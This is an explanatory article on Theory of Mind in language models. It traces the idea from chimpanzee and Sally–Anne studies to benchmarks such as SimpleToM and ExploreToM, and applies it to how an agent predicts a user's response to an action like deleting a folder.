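# Theory of Mind in Language Models and the Prediction of Responses to an Agent's Actions

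## What it means to predict a response by modelling a mind

Theory of Mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The term began in research on chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists then adopted it to study young children, and computer scientists now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software built on these models sends emails, edits files and makes purchases on people's behalf, and whether such an action succeeds often depends on how someone responds. One way to predict the response is to work out what that person believes and wants.

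### From chimpanzees to Sally and Anne

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning whether it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called such a system of inferences a theory because the states can't be observed directly and because it can be used to predict what others will do.

The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, who watched thirty-second films of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing the solution (such as the actor stepping onto a box), and left the room while she chose. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks off a box before moving it.

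Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would do there. Premack and Woodruff tested the second idea by filming Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", an acquaintance she showed no affection for. She picked the good outcome in all eight trials for Keith but in only two of eight for Bill, so her choice depended on which actor was in the cage. They could not yet rule out the explanation from familiarity, and they did not want to rule it out altogether. They thought that expectations do rest on association in familiar situations, and that a theory is needed to generate them only in novel ones.

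Another difficulty with the films is that the actor's view of the situation matches the situation itself. The actor presumably knows that a key opens a locked cage, and so does Sarah. An animal that understood keys but not what anyone knows could therefore pick the same photograph. To separate understanding the situation from understanding the actor's view of it, a test needs a person who is wrong about something.

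*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used such a test, adapted from a puppet play by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. It became known as the Sally–Anne test. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. It was given by 23 of 27 typically developing children, 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children. Children under four usually point to the box.

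Sally has a false belief, meaning a belief that the facts contradict. Because Anne moved the marble, a child who answers from Sally's belief gives a different answer from a child who answers from the marble's location. If Anne had left the marble alone, both children would have said "basket", and the experimenter could not have told them apart.

The question, though, concerns what Sally will *do*. The child has to work out what she thinks and then what someone who thinks so would do, and one correct answer covers both steps. Other parts of the ability come apart too. When Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research on the chimpanzee question, they found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, and none that they understand false beliefs. (Eye-tracking experiments published in 2016 have since suggested that apes do anticipate where a mistaken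 individual will look.)

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples and becomes essentially a text predictor. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a check proves correct. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

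Here, an agent is a language model that takes actions through tools as well as writing text. The tools may include a web browser, a store of notes or control of a computer. This makes misreading someone more harmful. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, imagines a user who vents frustration with their boss but only wants clarity about a new project. If a chatbot takes this for a wish to resign, it gives odd advice, whereas an agent may send the resignation email.

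### The formula

Suppose an agent has a history *h*, everything it has observed and done so far. It can take one of several actions *a*, and each action may meet with several responses *r*. A score U(a, r) states how good it is to have done *a* and met with *r*. The agent should then choose the action with the highest value of

Σᵣ P(r | a, h) · U(a, r)

which is the average score over the possible responses, each weighted by its probability. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, work with a many-step version, in which the agent seeks the highest total reward given how the others behave. One step is enough to show the structure.

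The hard part is P(r | a, h), the probability of a response given the action and the history. Theory of Mind offers one way to get it:

P(r | a, h) = Σₘ P(m | h) · P(r | a, m)

Here *m* runs over the mental states that the other person might be in just before the agent acts. The equation rests on the assumption that, once *m* is fixed, the history gives no further information about the response. So *m* must also include anything else that shapes the response, such as a habit of clicking "yes" without reading, or the prediction will not account for it.

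To supply P(m | h), a model has to infer how likely each set of beliefs and wants is, given what the person has seen, said and done. Researchers often do this by testing how well each candidate set predicts the person's actions. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) computes how probable the person's actions are under each hypothesis about their goal and belief, and keeps the hypothesis that makes those actions most probable. A language model can supply the probabilities. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a human build something together, and the robot does not know the human's target. A language model predicts what the human would do under each candidate target and compares that with what the human did. The method can also handle mistaken people because, as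 *Who Knows What* (2026) points out, an action can be rational under a false belief.

P(r | a, m) runs forwards, from what a person believes and wants to how they will respond. A model can be good at this prediction and poor at inferring the beliefs and desires, or the reverse, so it helps to test the two separately. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) isolates the forward step. The experimenters wrote a prompt for each of the 243 combinations of nine beliefs, three desires and nine states of the world, and asked which container a man called Jason would open. They took the probabilities that the model gave to the next word ("box" or "basket") as its prediction. Each prompt stated Jason's beliefs and desires, so the model did not have to infer them.

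U(a, r) involves no psychology. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and an agent with a bad U will do the wrong thing even if its predictions are perfect.

### A folder with no backup

An agent clearing space on a user's disk asks the user to confirm deleting a folder. The folder holds the only copy of a report. The agent has checked and found no backup, but the user probably thinks there is one.

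How probably? Say the agent starts from even odds. The user then writes "just clear whatever is biggest", a message nine times as likely from someone who believes in a backup as from someone who does not. Bayes' rule turns even odds into nine to one, so P(m | h) for the belief in a backup is 0.9. Suppose further that a user with this belief approves the deletion with probability 0.95, and a user without it with probability 0.05. The predicted chance of approval is

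0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

An agent that substitutes its own knowledge for the user's makes the same mistake as the child who points to Anne's box. The agent has found no backup, so it assumes the user knows this too. The 0.9 then becomes 0, and the prediction falls to 0.05.

This mistake is easy to build in. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should simulate that person with its own thinking process. The idea comes from simulation theory, a school of psychology which holds that people predict others by asking how they themselves would behave in the same situation. But the full question is how they would behave in that situation with the other person's beliefs and desires, which the second agent leaves out.

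The error changes what the agent does. Suppose that losing the report scores −100, keeping it scores 0, and adding a warning ("this is the only copy") subtracts 1 for the interruption. Suppose also that the user believes the warning, so the probability of approval drops to 0.05. The first agent expects −86 from the question alone and −6 with the warning, so it warns the user. The second agent expects −5 from the question alone and −6 with the warning, so it leaves the warning out. These numbers are invented, but researchers have begun to test this kind of situation. *BASIS* (2026) studies agents whose users make requests based on false assumptions about the state of the environment.

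### Minds, habits and mechanisms

If the user had approved 86 of the last 100 deletion requests, an agent could have reached 0.86 by counting, without considering what the user believes. Counting can predict responses very well. Riemer and colleagues set up 100-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, and their simplest predictor, a table of frequencies, correctly predicted 97.4% of the opponent's moves.

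The two methods give different predictions when something unusual happens. Suppose the backup service emailed the user this morning to report a failure, and the agent has seen the email. The count still gives 0.86. An agent that models the user's mind lowers the probability that the user believes there is a backup, perhaps to 0.1, and predicts 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. Premack and Woodruff drew much the same contrast when they assigned familiar cases to association and novel ones to theory. Cuzzolin also expects Theory of Mind to be useful in rare situations, and adds that, unlike a pattern-matcher, it can explain why someone acted.

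Riemer and colleagues are not convinced that a predictor needs an explicit model of the mind. It may predict just as well by tracking some other quantity that varies exactly as the person's belief does. They are right that you cannot tell from accuracy alone which method a system uses. A richer statistical model that had learned from many users who received failure notices would also have got the folder right. Cuzzolin concedes that if people and machines learn their theories of others from observation, how those theories could extend beyond what anyone has observed is still an open question. For an agent about to act, the useful test is whether its predictions hold up in circumstances unlike those it learned from, and claiming to model minds does not show that they will.

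Some responses don't come from a mind. Once the user approves, the file system either erases the folder or moves it to a recycle bin, depending on permissions and settings. The agent may be uncertain about those settings and can sum over the possibilities, just as it sums over beliefs, but the file system has no point of view to reconstruct. Psychologists needed to make the same distinction to interpret the Sally–Anne test, because a child might fail it for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, like Sally's belief, but it doesn't involve a mind. Computers contain many similarly outdated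 records, such as a search index that still lists a deleted file.

The boundary is partly a matter of convenience. As Street notes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is justified to the extent that it helps explain and predict what the system does. Ascribing them to the recycle bin does very little to help explain or predict its behaviour.

### What there is to test

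In the folder example, asking a model whether the user thinks a backup exists measures explicit Theory of Mind, the ability to state correctly what someone believes, knows or wants when asked. Asking whether the user will approve the deletion measures applied Theory of Mind, the ability to use a person's mental state to predict or judge their behaviour. The benchmark *SimpleToM* (2024) also tests judgement, with questions about whether a character's action was reasonable. Approving the deletion, for example, is reasonable for someone who believes a backup exists.

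Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measure this gap by subtracting a model's accuracy on applied questions from its accuracy on explicit ones. They want both figures reported because an average may not reflect how the model performs on either kind of question. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 51.5% overall on SimpleToM, but 99.4% on recognising mental states and 28.9% on predicting behaviour. The three models in their study date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the leading models of late 2026.

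An agent might predict approval at 0.86 and send the bare question anyway. Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, it would have literal Theory of Mind, because it makes the prediction, but lack functional Theory of Mind, which is adapting one's own action to what one predicts another will do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a case of the "knowing-doing gap". Because literal Theory of Mind covers predictions of beliefs and intentions as well as actions, a high literal score doesn't show whether the model recognised the belief, foresaw the behaviour, or both.

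An agent can also try to change the user's belief. It might first ask whether the user has another copy, learn that they think so, and then show them the empty backup directory. This is planning Theory of Mind, which means finding out what someone believes and wants, then choosing actions to change those beliefs or desires in an intended way. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) ties this ability to an understanding of mental states as *causes* of behaviour, rather than a learned association between cues and behaviour. The agent has reason to correct the user's belief only if it expects the correction to change the user's decision.

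Besides approving or refusing, real users may ask what is in the folder, lose patience or change the subject. Forecasting such replies is a separate task, for which developers use user simulators, models that play a human user to train or test an assistant. The counterpart for the file system is a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Either kind of forecast may come with a probability, which is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. For example, across all the cases where an agent gives approval a probability of 0.86, users should approve about 86% of the time. An agent can be poorly calibrated even when its best guess is usually right.

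## Recognising what someone believes or intends

Explicit Theory of Mind is the ability to state correctly what someone believes, knows or wants. It is the easiest kind to test, because a researcher can give a model a story, ask about a character and check the answer against the story. Two papers from February 2023 used this method and reached opposite conclusions. One reported that a language model performed as well as a nine-year-old, while the other concluded that Theory of Mind had "probably not" emerged in such models. Both tested GPT-3.5, from the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, and used some of the same stories.

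### The popcorn bag

For *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories. Half repeat the Sally–Anne plot with other characters. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The other half use a misleading container. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside.

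Kosinski followed each story with an unfinished sentence and recorded the model's probabilities for the next word. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% when the sentence was about what Sam believes is in the bag, and "popcorn" 100% when it was about what she sees on opening it. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model completed three such sentences correctly, both in the original story and in a version with the contents and label swapped. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks, and a version from ten months earlier solved 70%. He found no sign that anyone had deliberately built in the ability, and suggested that it had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

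Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took one story of each kind and made small changes that should alter the answer. GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the original answer.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
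| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
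| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The most damaging result concerns Mark. He put the cat in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 answered that he would think it was in the basket, as you would expect from a system that had learned how Sally–Anne stories usually end. Some of the other failures are harder to interpret, and Ullman allowed that the model might have misunderstood the scene rather than the belief. GPT-3.5 also got one version of the transparent bag right, leaning towards popcorn when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. An earlier draft had reported a failure there too, but Ullman traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt.

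Eight failures would barely lower an average over many successes, but Ullman thought averaging was the wrong way to judge. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has 99% learned to multiply. The failure suggests that it has memorised answers.

### Characters who are right

Kosinski (2023) replied in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how common such failures were, and that GPT-3.5 might simply not have understood what transparency is. He also rebuilt the test to address the criticism.

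Each task now had a false-belief story and three near-copies in which the character's belief is correct. In one, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label; in another, the label is accurate; in the third, a cousin tells her what is inside. A model that always predicts a false belief will fail these three. Kosinski then reversed all four stories and followed each of the resulting eight with two prompts. To solve the task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly.

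The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks with misleading containers and 60% of those with moved objects, or 75% overall. Kosinski compared this with the performance of six-year-old children. GPT-3.5 did much worse. According to the revised paper, it scored 90% on the original stories, but this fell to 60% when Kosinski rewrote them and to 20% when he added the stories in which the character is right.

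Some of GPT-3.5's drop is arithmetic, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had been assuming characters are wrong. If the three added kinds of story were exactly as hard as the false-belief kind, and errors were independent, a model that passed 60% of each kind would pass all four in only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of tasks, which is lower than the 20% GPT-3.5 achieved. Ullman's variations are better evidence of a shortcut, because the same answer persisted after the reason for it was removed. The comparison with children is also loose because, as Kosinski noted, studies of people typically score less strictly.

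### People on the same tests

Neither paper had tested people on its stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested both people and models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, with 1,907 human participants across all their experiments. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", which involve things like misdirection. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. In case the models had memorised the published items, the researchers wrote new ones with the same logic.

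People and models both scored at ceiling on false-belief tests, and the new items made almost no difference. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hinting and strange stories. The hinting test requires working out what a speaker wants but does not say, so this result concerns intentions as well as beliefs.

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, but Jill has just bought them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually replied that the story did not give enough information, and only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it had been able to work out the answer but had not committed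 to it.

Llama 2 scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but the correct answer to the test's key question, whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, is always no. The researchers wrote new stories, some implying that the speaker did know and others neutral. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the two kinds differently, but Llama 2 did not, so its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to say that the speaker didn't know.

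Strachan and colleagues also reran variations like Ullman's. The GPT models again did badly, but a sample of 757 people also failed half of the variations. This weakens the assumption that the changes are trivial for anyone who has a Theory of Mind, though GPT-3.5's failure on the question about Mark still counts against it unless people fail that question too.

Later models have little trouble with short stories of this sort. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a harder version, in which the respondent states how probable it is that a character will look in each container. The psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom had devised this version to measure the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of one's own knowledge to bias predictions about someone who lacks it. GPT-5 (2025) assigned a probability of about 100% to the container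 that matched the character's belief in every condition, whether it reasoned briefly or at length. GPT-4o (2024) was inconsistent, giving that container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of December 2026 on Kosinski's 40 tasks or Ullman's eight variations. Such scores would mean less now because both sets have been online since 2023 and may be in the models' training data. Ullman remarked in a footnote that his paper was probably making future researchers' work harder.

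### Stories that nobody has read

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and tracks every character's beliefs as the plot unfolds. A story is a sequence of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Each action has preconditions (Charles can't enter the kitchen if he is already in it) and fixed effects on the world and on each character's beliefs about the world and the other characters.

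If Beth salts an apple in front of Anne while Charles is out of the room and Diane watches in secret, the program records that Beth, Anne and Diane know about the salt, that Charles doesn't, and that Beth doesn't know that Diane knows. Earlier generators didn't include secret watchers or characters who miss something because they are looking at their phones. When two people witnessed an event in those generators, each always knew that the other had seen it. The program also distinguishes changes that are visible afterwards, such as peeling the apple, from those that aren't, such as poisoning it. It takes its questions and answers directly from these records, so no language model has to judge what anyone believes. A language model only supplies plausible names, objects and settings and, if wanted, turns the plot into prose.

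ExploreToM then looks for plots that a particular model gets wrong. It extends a story a few actions at a time and gives each partial story *s* a cost

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the target model's accuracy on questions about *s*, and h(s) is higher the less often randomly sampled continuations meet the user's requirements, such as a set number of characters. A standard algorithm, A* search, keeps extending the stories with the lowest cost, which steers it towards plots where the model fails.

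A search selected the test stories because the models failed on them. On questions about a single character's beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one type of plot, in which characters move objects between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on plots with moved objects and secret or distracted witnesses. These were the worst results among 18 plot types. On plots built around private chat, GPT-4o scored 77% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 75%. The 9% shows that an adversarial search can find plots that defeat GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o fails on ordinary ones. A fair figure for a current model would require a new search aimed at that model.

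Sclar and colleagues found that the models struggled partly because they lost track of where things were, even before they had to reason about beliefs. Further training on tracking alone was not enough to improve a model's Theory of Mind, and the training stories had to require Theory of Mind themselves.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, generate stories by fixing a few key events and filling in the rest at random, instead of searching for stories that models get wrong. Characters walk between rooms and see where others go only if they are in the same room. In one example, Bob and Alice meet, Alice leaves for a second room, and she later moves to a third without Bob's knowledge. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is. Twelve students averaged 96% on such questions. GPT-4 and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 100%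 on the classic Sally–Anne story but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length, so the familiar plot evidently helps.

A 2026 revision tested newer models on stories of 100 events, using a nested question about where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. It also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which has the same answer but doesn't mention anyone's thoughts. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did worse on the belief question. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, released three years apart, differed by only nine points on that question.

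The comparison is not quite even, because the event question specifies which moment to look for, while the belief question requires the model to work out which moment matters. But working that out is a large part of reasoning about beliefs, so the comparison is still fair evidence that this step is hard. When models erred, they often named the place where the characters had first encountered each other.

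Getachew and Saparov also tested whether models could infer intentions. They gave the models stories that described only the characters' movements and asked whom one character was trying to follow. Every model scored lowest on these stories.

### Reading the story and reading the mind

If models lose track of events, better reading comprehension alone might raise their belief scores. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, looked for this trend in 11 small, publicly downloadable models released by Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI in 2023 and 2024. Every question had two options, and the score was the probability the model gave the correct option divided by the total it gave both, so guessing earns 0.5. Every model averaged below 0.6 on the false-belief tasks. Post-training improved comprehension in every model family that allowed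 a before-and-after comparison, while scores on stories about victims of deception fell. In Llama-3-8B, comprehension rose from 0.56 to 0.85 and the deception score fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that models' reading had improved more than their Theory of Mind. Their items don't support so strong a conclusion, because the "false-belief" questions, taken from SimpleToM, ask what a person will do, for example whether Lisa will drink a herbal tea whose maker conceals a toxic ingredient. These questions test applied Theory of Mind, so a low score doesn't show that a model misjudged what Lisa believes. A score of 0.20 is also much worse than guessing. The model favoured the answer in which Lisa reports the company, as if she knew about the toxic ingredient. They also gave post-trained models plain text without the chat format they were trained on, which may have lowered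 the scores.

A cleaner way to separate the skills is to do part of the task for the model and measure how much its score improves. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called PDDL-MIND in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. They distinguish three things a model must do with a long story: parse the sentences into events, track the state of the world as events accumulate, and infer what someone believes or wants.

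In PDDL-MIND, the language model first describes the starting situation and translates the story into a list of events, using a fixed vocabulary of seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell). An ordinary program then goes through the list. It ignores any action that is impossible in the current state, such as opening a container that isn't there, and updates the state after each of the others. The language model then receives this checked record and answers the question. Yi and colleagues also tested the system without the checking to measure how much parsing alone contributed.

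| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A parsed list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The checked record of world states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

The stories in MMToM-QA follow one person around a house, and those in MuMa-ToM have several people acting and talking. In a third benchmark, FanToM, people join and leave conversations. The parsed list scored 74.7% on FanToM and the checked record scored 80.0%, compared with 87.5% for humans.

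Parsing accounts for most of the improvement, and tracking adds around ten points on the two benchmarks in the table. Yi and colleagues read 40 of the remaining wrong answers. The record was faulty in 13 of them, and in the other 27 the model reasoned badly from a correct record. In one of those 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, but GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips. The total error rate was about 12%, and they attribute roughly eight percentage points of it to bad reasoning about beliefs and goals. They conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they keep poor records.

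The MMToM-QA results support this. Given the story, GPT-4o answered 85.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but only 43.5% of those about goals. Given the checked record of what people did, it answered 91.0% of the belief questions and 85.7% of the goal questions correctly. Unexpectedly, most of its errors on this benchmark had been about goals, and the record was enough to remove most of them.

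I would not go as far as Yi and colleagues do on beliefs, though, and this is the weak point in their argument.

PDDL-MIND's record lists everything that each person has seen or heard. Once you know that Sally last saw the marble in the basket, you have nearly answered the Sally–Anne question. Much of the bookkeeping that PDDL-MIND takes over is therefore what other researchers would call inferring a belief. Getachew and Saparov's paired questions support this reading, since models did worse when they had to work out for themselves which events a character's belief rested on. The PDDL-MIND experiment still shows that a low score on a long story is poor evidence that a model can't reason about minds. It also suggests a simple remedy for agents, which can log which messages a user has opened instead of reconstructing this from a long conversation.

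*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models in September on 1,800 questions, which covered beliefs about other people's beliefs and included control questions. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. The paper's HopTrace method raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%. The models ran without extended thinking, so these results may understate what they can do. Still, the scores are far below GPT-5's near-perfect results on questions about a single mistaken character.

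### From a correct answer to an attributed belief

What would it take to get from "the model answered correctly" to "the model attributed a belief"? The argument needs something like these premises:

1. The model answers correctly across many stories, including ones in which the character is right.
2. It is not recalling the answers from its training text.
3. It is not relying on some cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer.
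4. A system that answers correctly under these conditions is attributing beliefs.

There is now good evidence that language models can reliably answer questions about one person's belief in a short story, but the evidence is much weaker for long stories and nested beliefs.

Simple recall is also fairly easy to exclude. Kosinski's assistant wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models he tested had trained on text from before September of that year. Strachan and colleagues' new items made no difference to results on false beliefs. Models may still benefit from familiarity with the *kind* of story, and the gap between their results on Sally–Anne and random plots suggests that they do. Kosinski replies that children, too, seem to learn about minds from stories and from situations in which people disagree, so learning from examples does not disqualify a model. That seems right, but a model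 may have learned from those examples either how beliefs depend on what people see or how such plots turn out, and only unfamiliar plots can distinguish the two. Ullman worried that even unfamiliar plots would stop working as a test once researchers published enough of them, because a model could learn the whole range of variations piece by piece.

Cues are harder to rule out, because a control excludes only the cues researchers have thought of. Stories with well-informed characters rule out the shortcut of assuming that the character is always wrong, and the neutral faux pas stories exposed Llama 2's tendency to attribute ignorance. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), responding to Kosinski in the letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of researchers on animal minds, who rule out rival explanations such as associative learning one at a time and build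 a case from several kinds of evidence. This never yields proof, but the remaining rival explanations become more contrived as others are ruled out.

Kosinski and Ullman disagree in principle about the last premise. Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have Theory of Mind or the tests never measured it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that when we judge a child, we also draw on what we know about how children's minds work and how little they have read. A test can therefore be valid for children even if passing it leaves doubt about whether a machine has Theory of Mind.

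The dispute does not need to be settled to use the term "explicit Theory of Mind", which covers only giving the right answer. Any stronger claim requires looking inside the model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-14B and reports components that respond whenever a representation differs from the present state of the world, whether it is a person's belief or an out-of-date photograph.

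Wrong answers need the same scrutiny as right ones, because a low score may mean that the model can't tell what someone believes, that it lost track of the story, or that it was too cautious to say. GPT-4 failed the faux pas test even though it could say which explanation was likelier, and GPT-4o failed on long stories that it could handle as a list of events. People also failed half of the variations that were supposed to be trivial for them.

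## Predicting what a person will do from what they believe

Predicting that someone will do nothing about a danger they are unaware of takes applied Theory of Mind. Many language models get this prediction wrong, even though it seems a small step from identifying the unawareness, which they do correctly almost every time.

The benchmark *SimpleToM* tests both steps on the same stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

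1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question measures explicit Theory of Mind and the other two measure applied Theory of Mind. To predict the behaviour, a model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can, then work out what an unsuspecting shopper would do. Judging the behaviour takes a further step, because buying mouldy crisps is foolish only if you know about the mould.

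The researchers use two invented cases to illustrate the harm such mistakes can cause. In one, a personal assistant has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a growth hormone. It assumes that its user, a professional athlete who eats there, also knows this and will refuse the burger, so it doesn't warn him, and he fails a drug test. In the other, an AI judge blames a woman for her husband's death because she packed contaminated carrots in his lunch, although she didn't know they were contaminated.

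### Two-sentence stories

Some earlier tests stated outright what a character noticed or thought, so a model could find the answer by matching keywords. The *SimpleToM* stories never state that the main character is unaware of something, so a model has to infer it from ordinary facts, such as that crisp cans are opaque and other people's phones are locked. The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, restaurant kitchens and medical conditions hidden under someone's clothes.

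Four language models from 2024 wrote 3,600 stories. Each story came with two actions, one that the character would take only if unaware of the key fact and one that they would take only if they somehow knew it. Three crowd workers, who had passed a qualifying test that 81 of 100 candidates failed, then checked every story. They judged whether the key fact was out of the ordinary, whether the character would miss it, and whether each action fitted the state of knowledge it was written for. The researchers dropped a story if any worker answered "no" on any of these points, which left 1,147 stories and 3,441 questions.

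They tested 21 models. Every question has two options, so guessing earns 50%.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (2024) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
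| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 have the two best results on behaviour and judgment, but reasoning models do not always score well. OpenAI's o1, released three months after o1-preview, scored 25 points lower on behaviour, and setting it to reason harder raised that score only to 60.2%. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, scored lower than o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on both applied questions.

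Saxena and colleagues measure the gap as explicit accuracy minus applied accuracy. With behaviour and judgment pooled, the gap is 46.3 points for GPT-5 (98.5 − 52.2) and 23.8 for o1-preview. A model can also have a small gap because it does badly on all three questions, as GPT-3.5 did, with a gap of only about 18 points.

### Worse than guessing

A model that had no idea what Mary would do should score about 50%. GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgment therefore can't come from ignorance alone. Suppose a model answers a share *c* of the questions by sound reasoning, gets a share *w* wrong by consistently following a mistaken rule, and guesses the rest. Then

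accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c* − *w*) / 2

which rearranges to *w* − *c* = 1 − 2 × accuracy. For GPT-4o this is 0.69, so on these assumptions the mistaken rule decided at least 69% of its judgments. For GPT-5, at 40.0%, the minimum is 20%. A score above 50% doesn't show that the rule is absent, since a model could follow it on a third of the questions and reason soundly on the others.

One of GPT-4o's answers suggests what the rule is. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to choose whether the neighbour would offer to help carry it or would keep a safe distance and alert animal control, and it chose animal control. Asked to think step by step, it first correctly restated that the snake was hidden in the toolbox and that the neighbour had seen Emily carrying it. It then reasoned that "the neighbor's primary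 concern would likely be safety" and described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, although nothing in the story gives the neighbour that knowledge. When asked directly whether the neighbour was aware of the snake, GPT-4o correctly said no.

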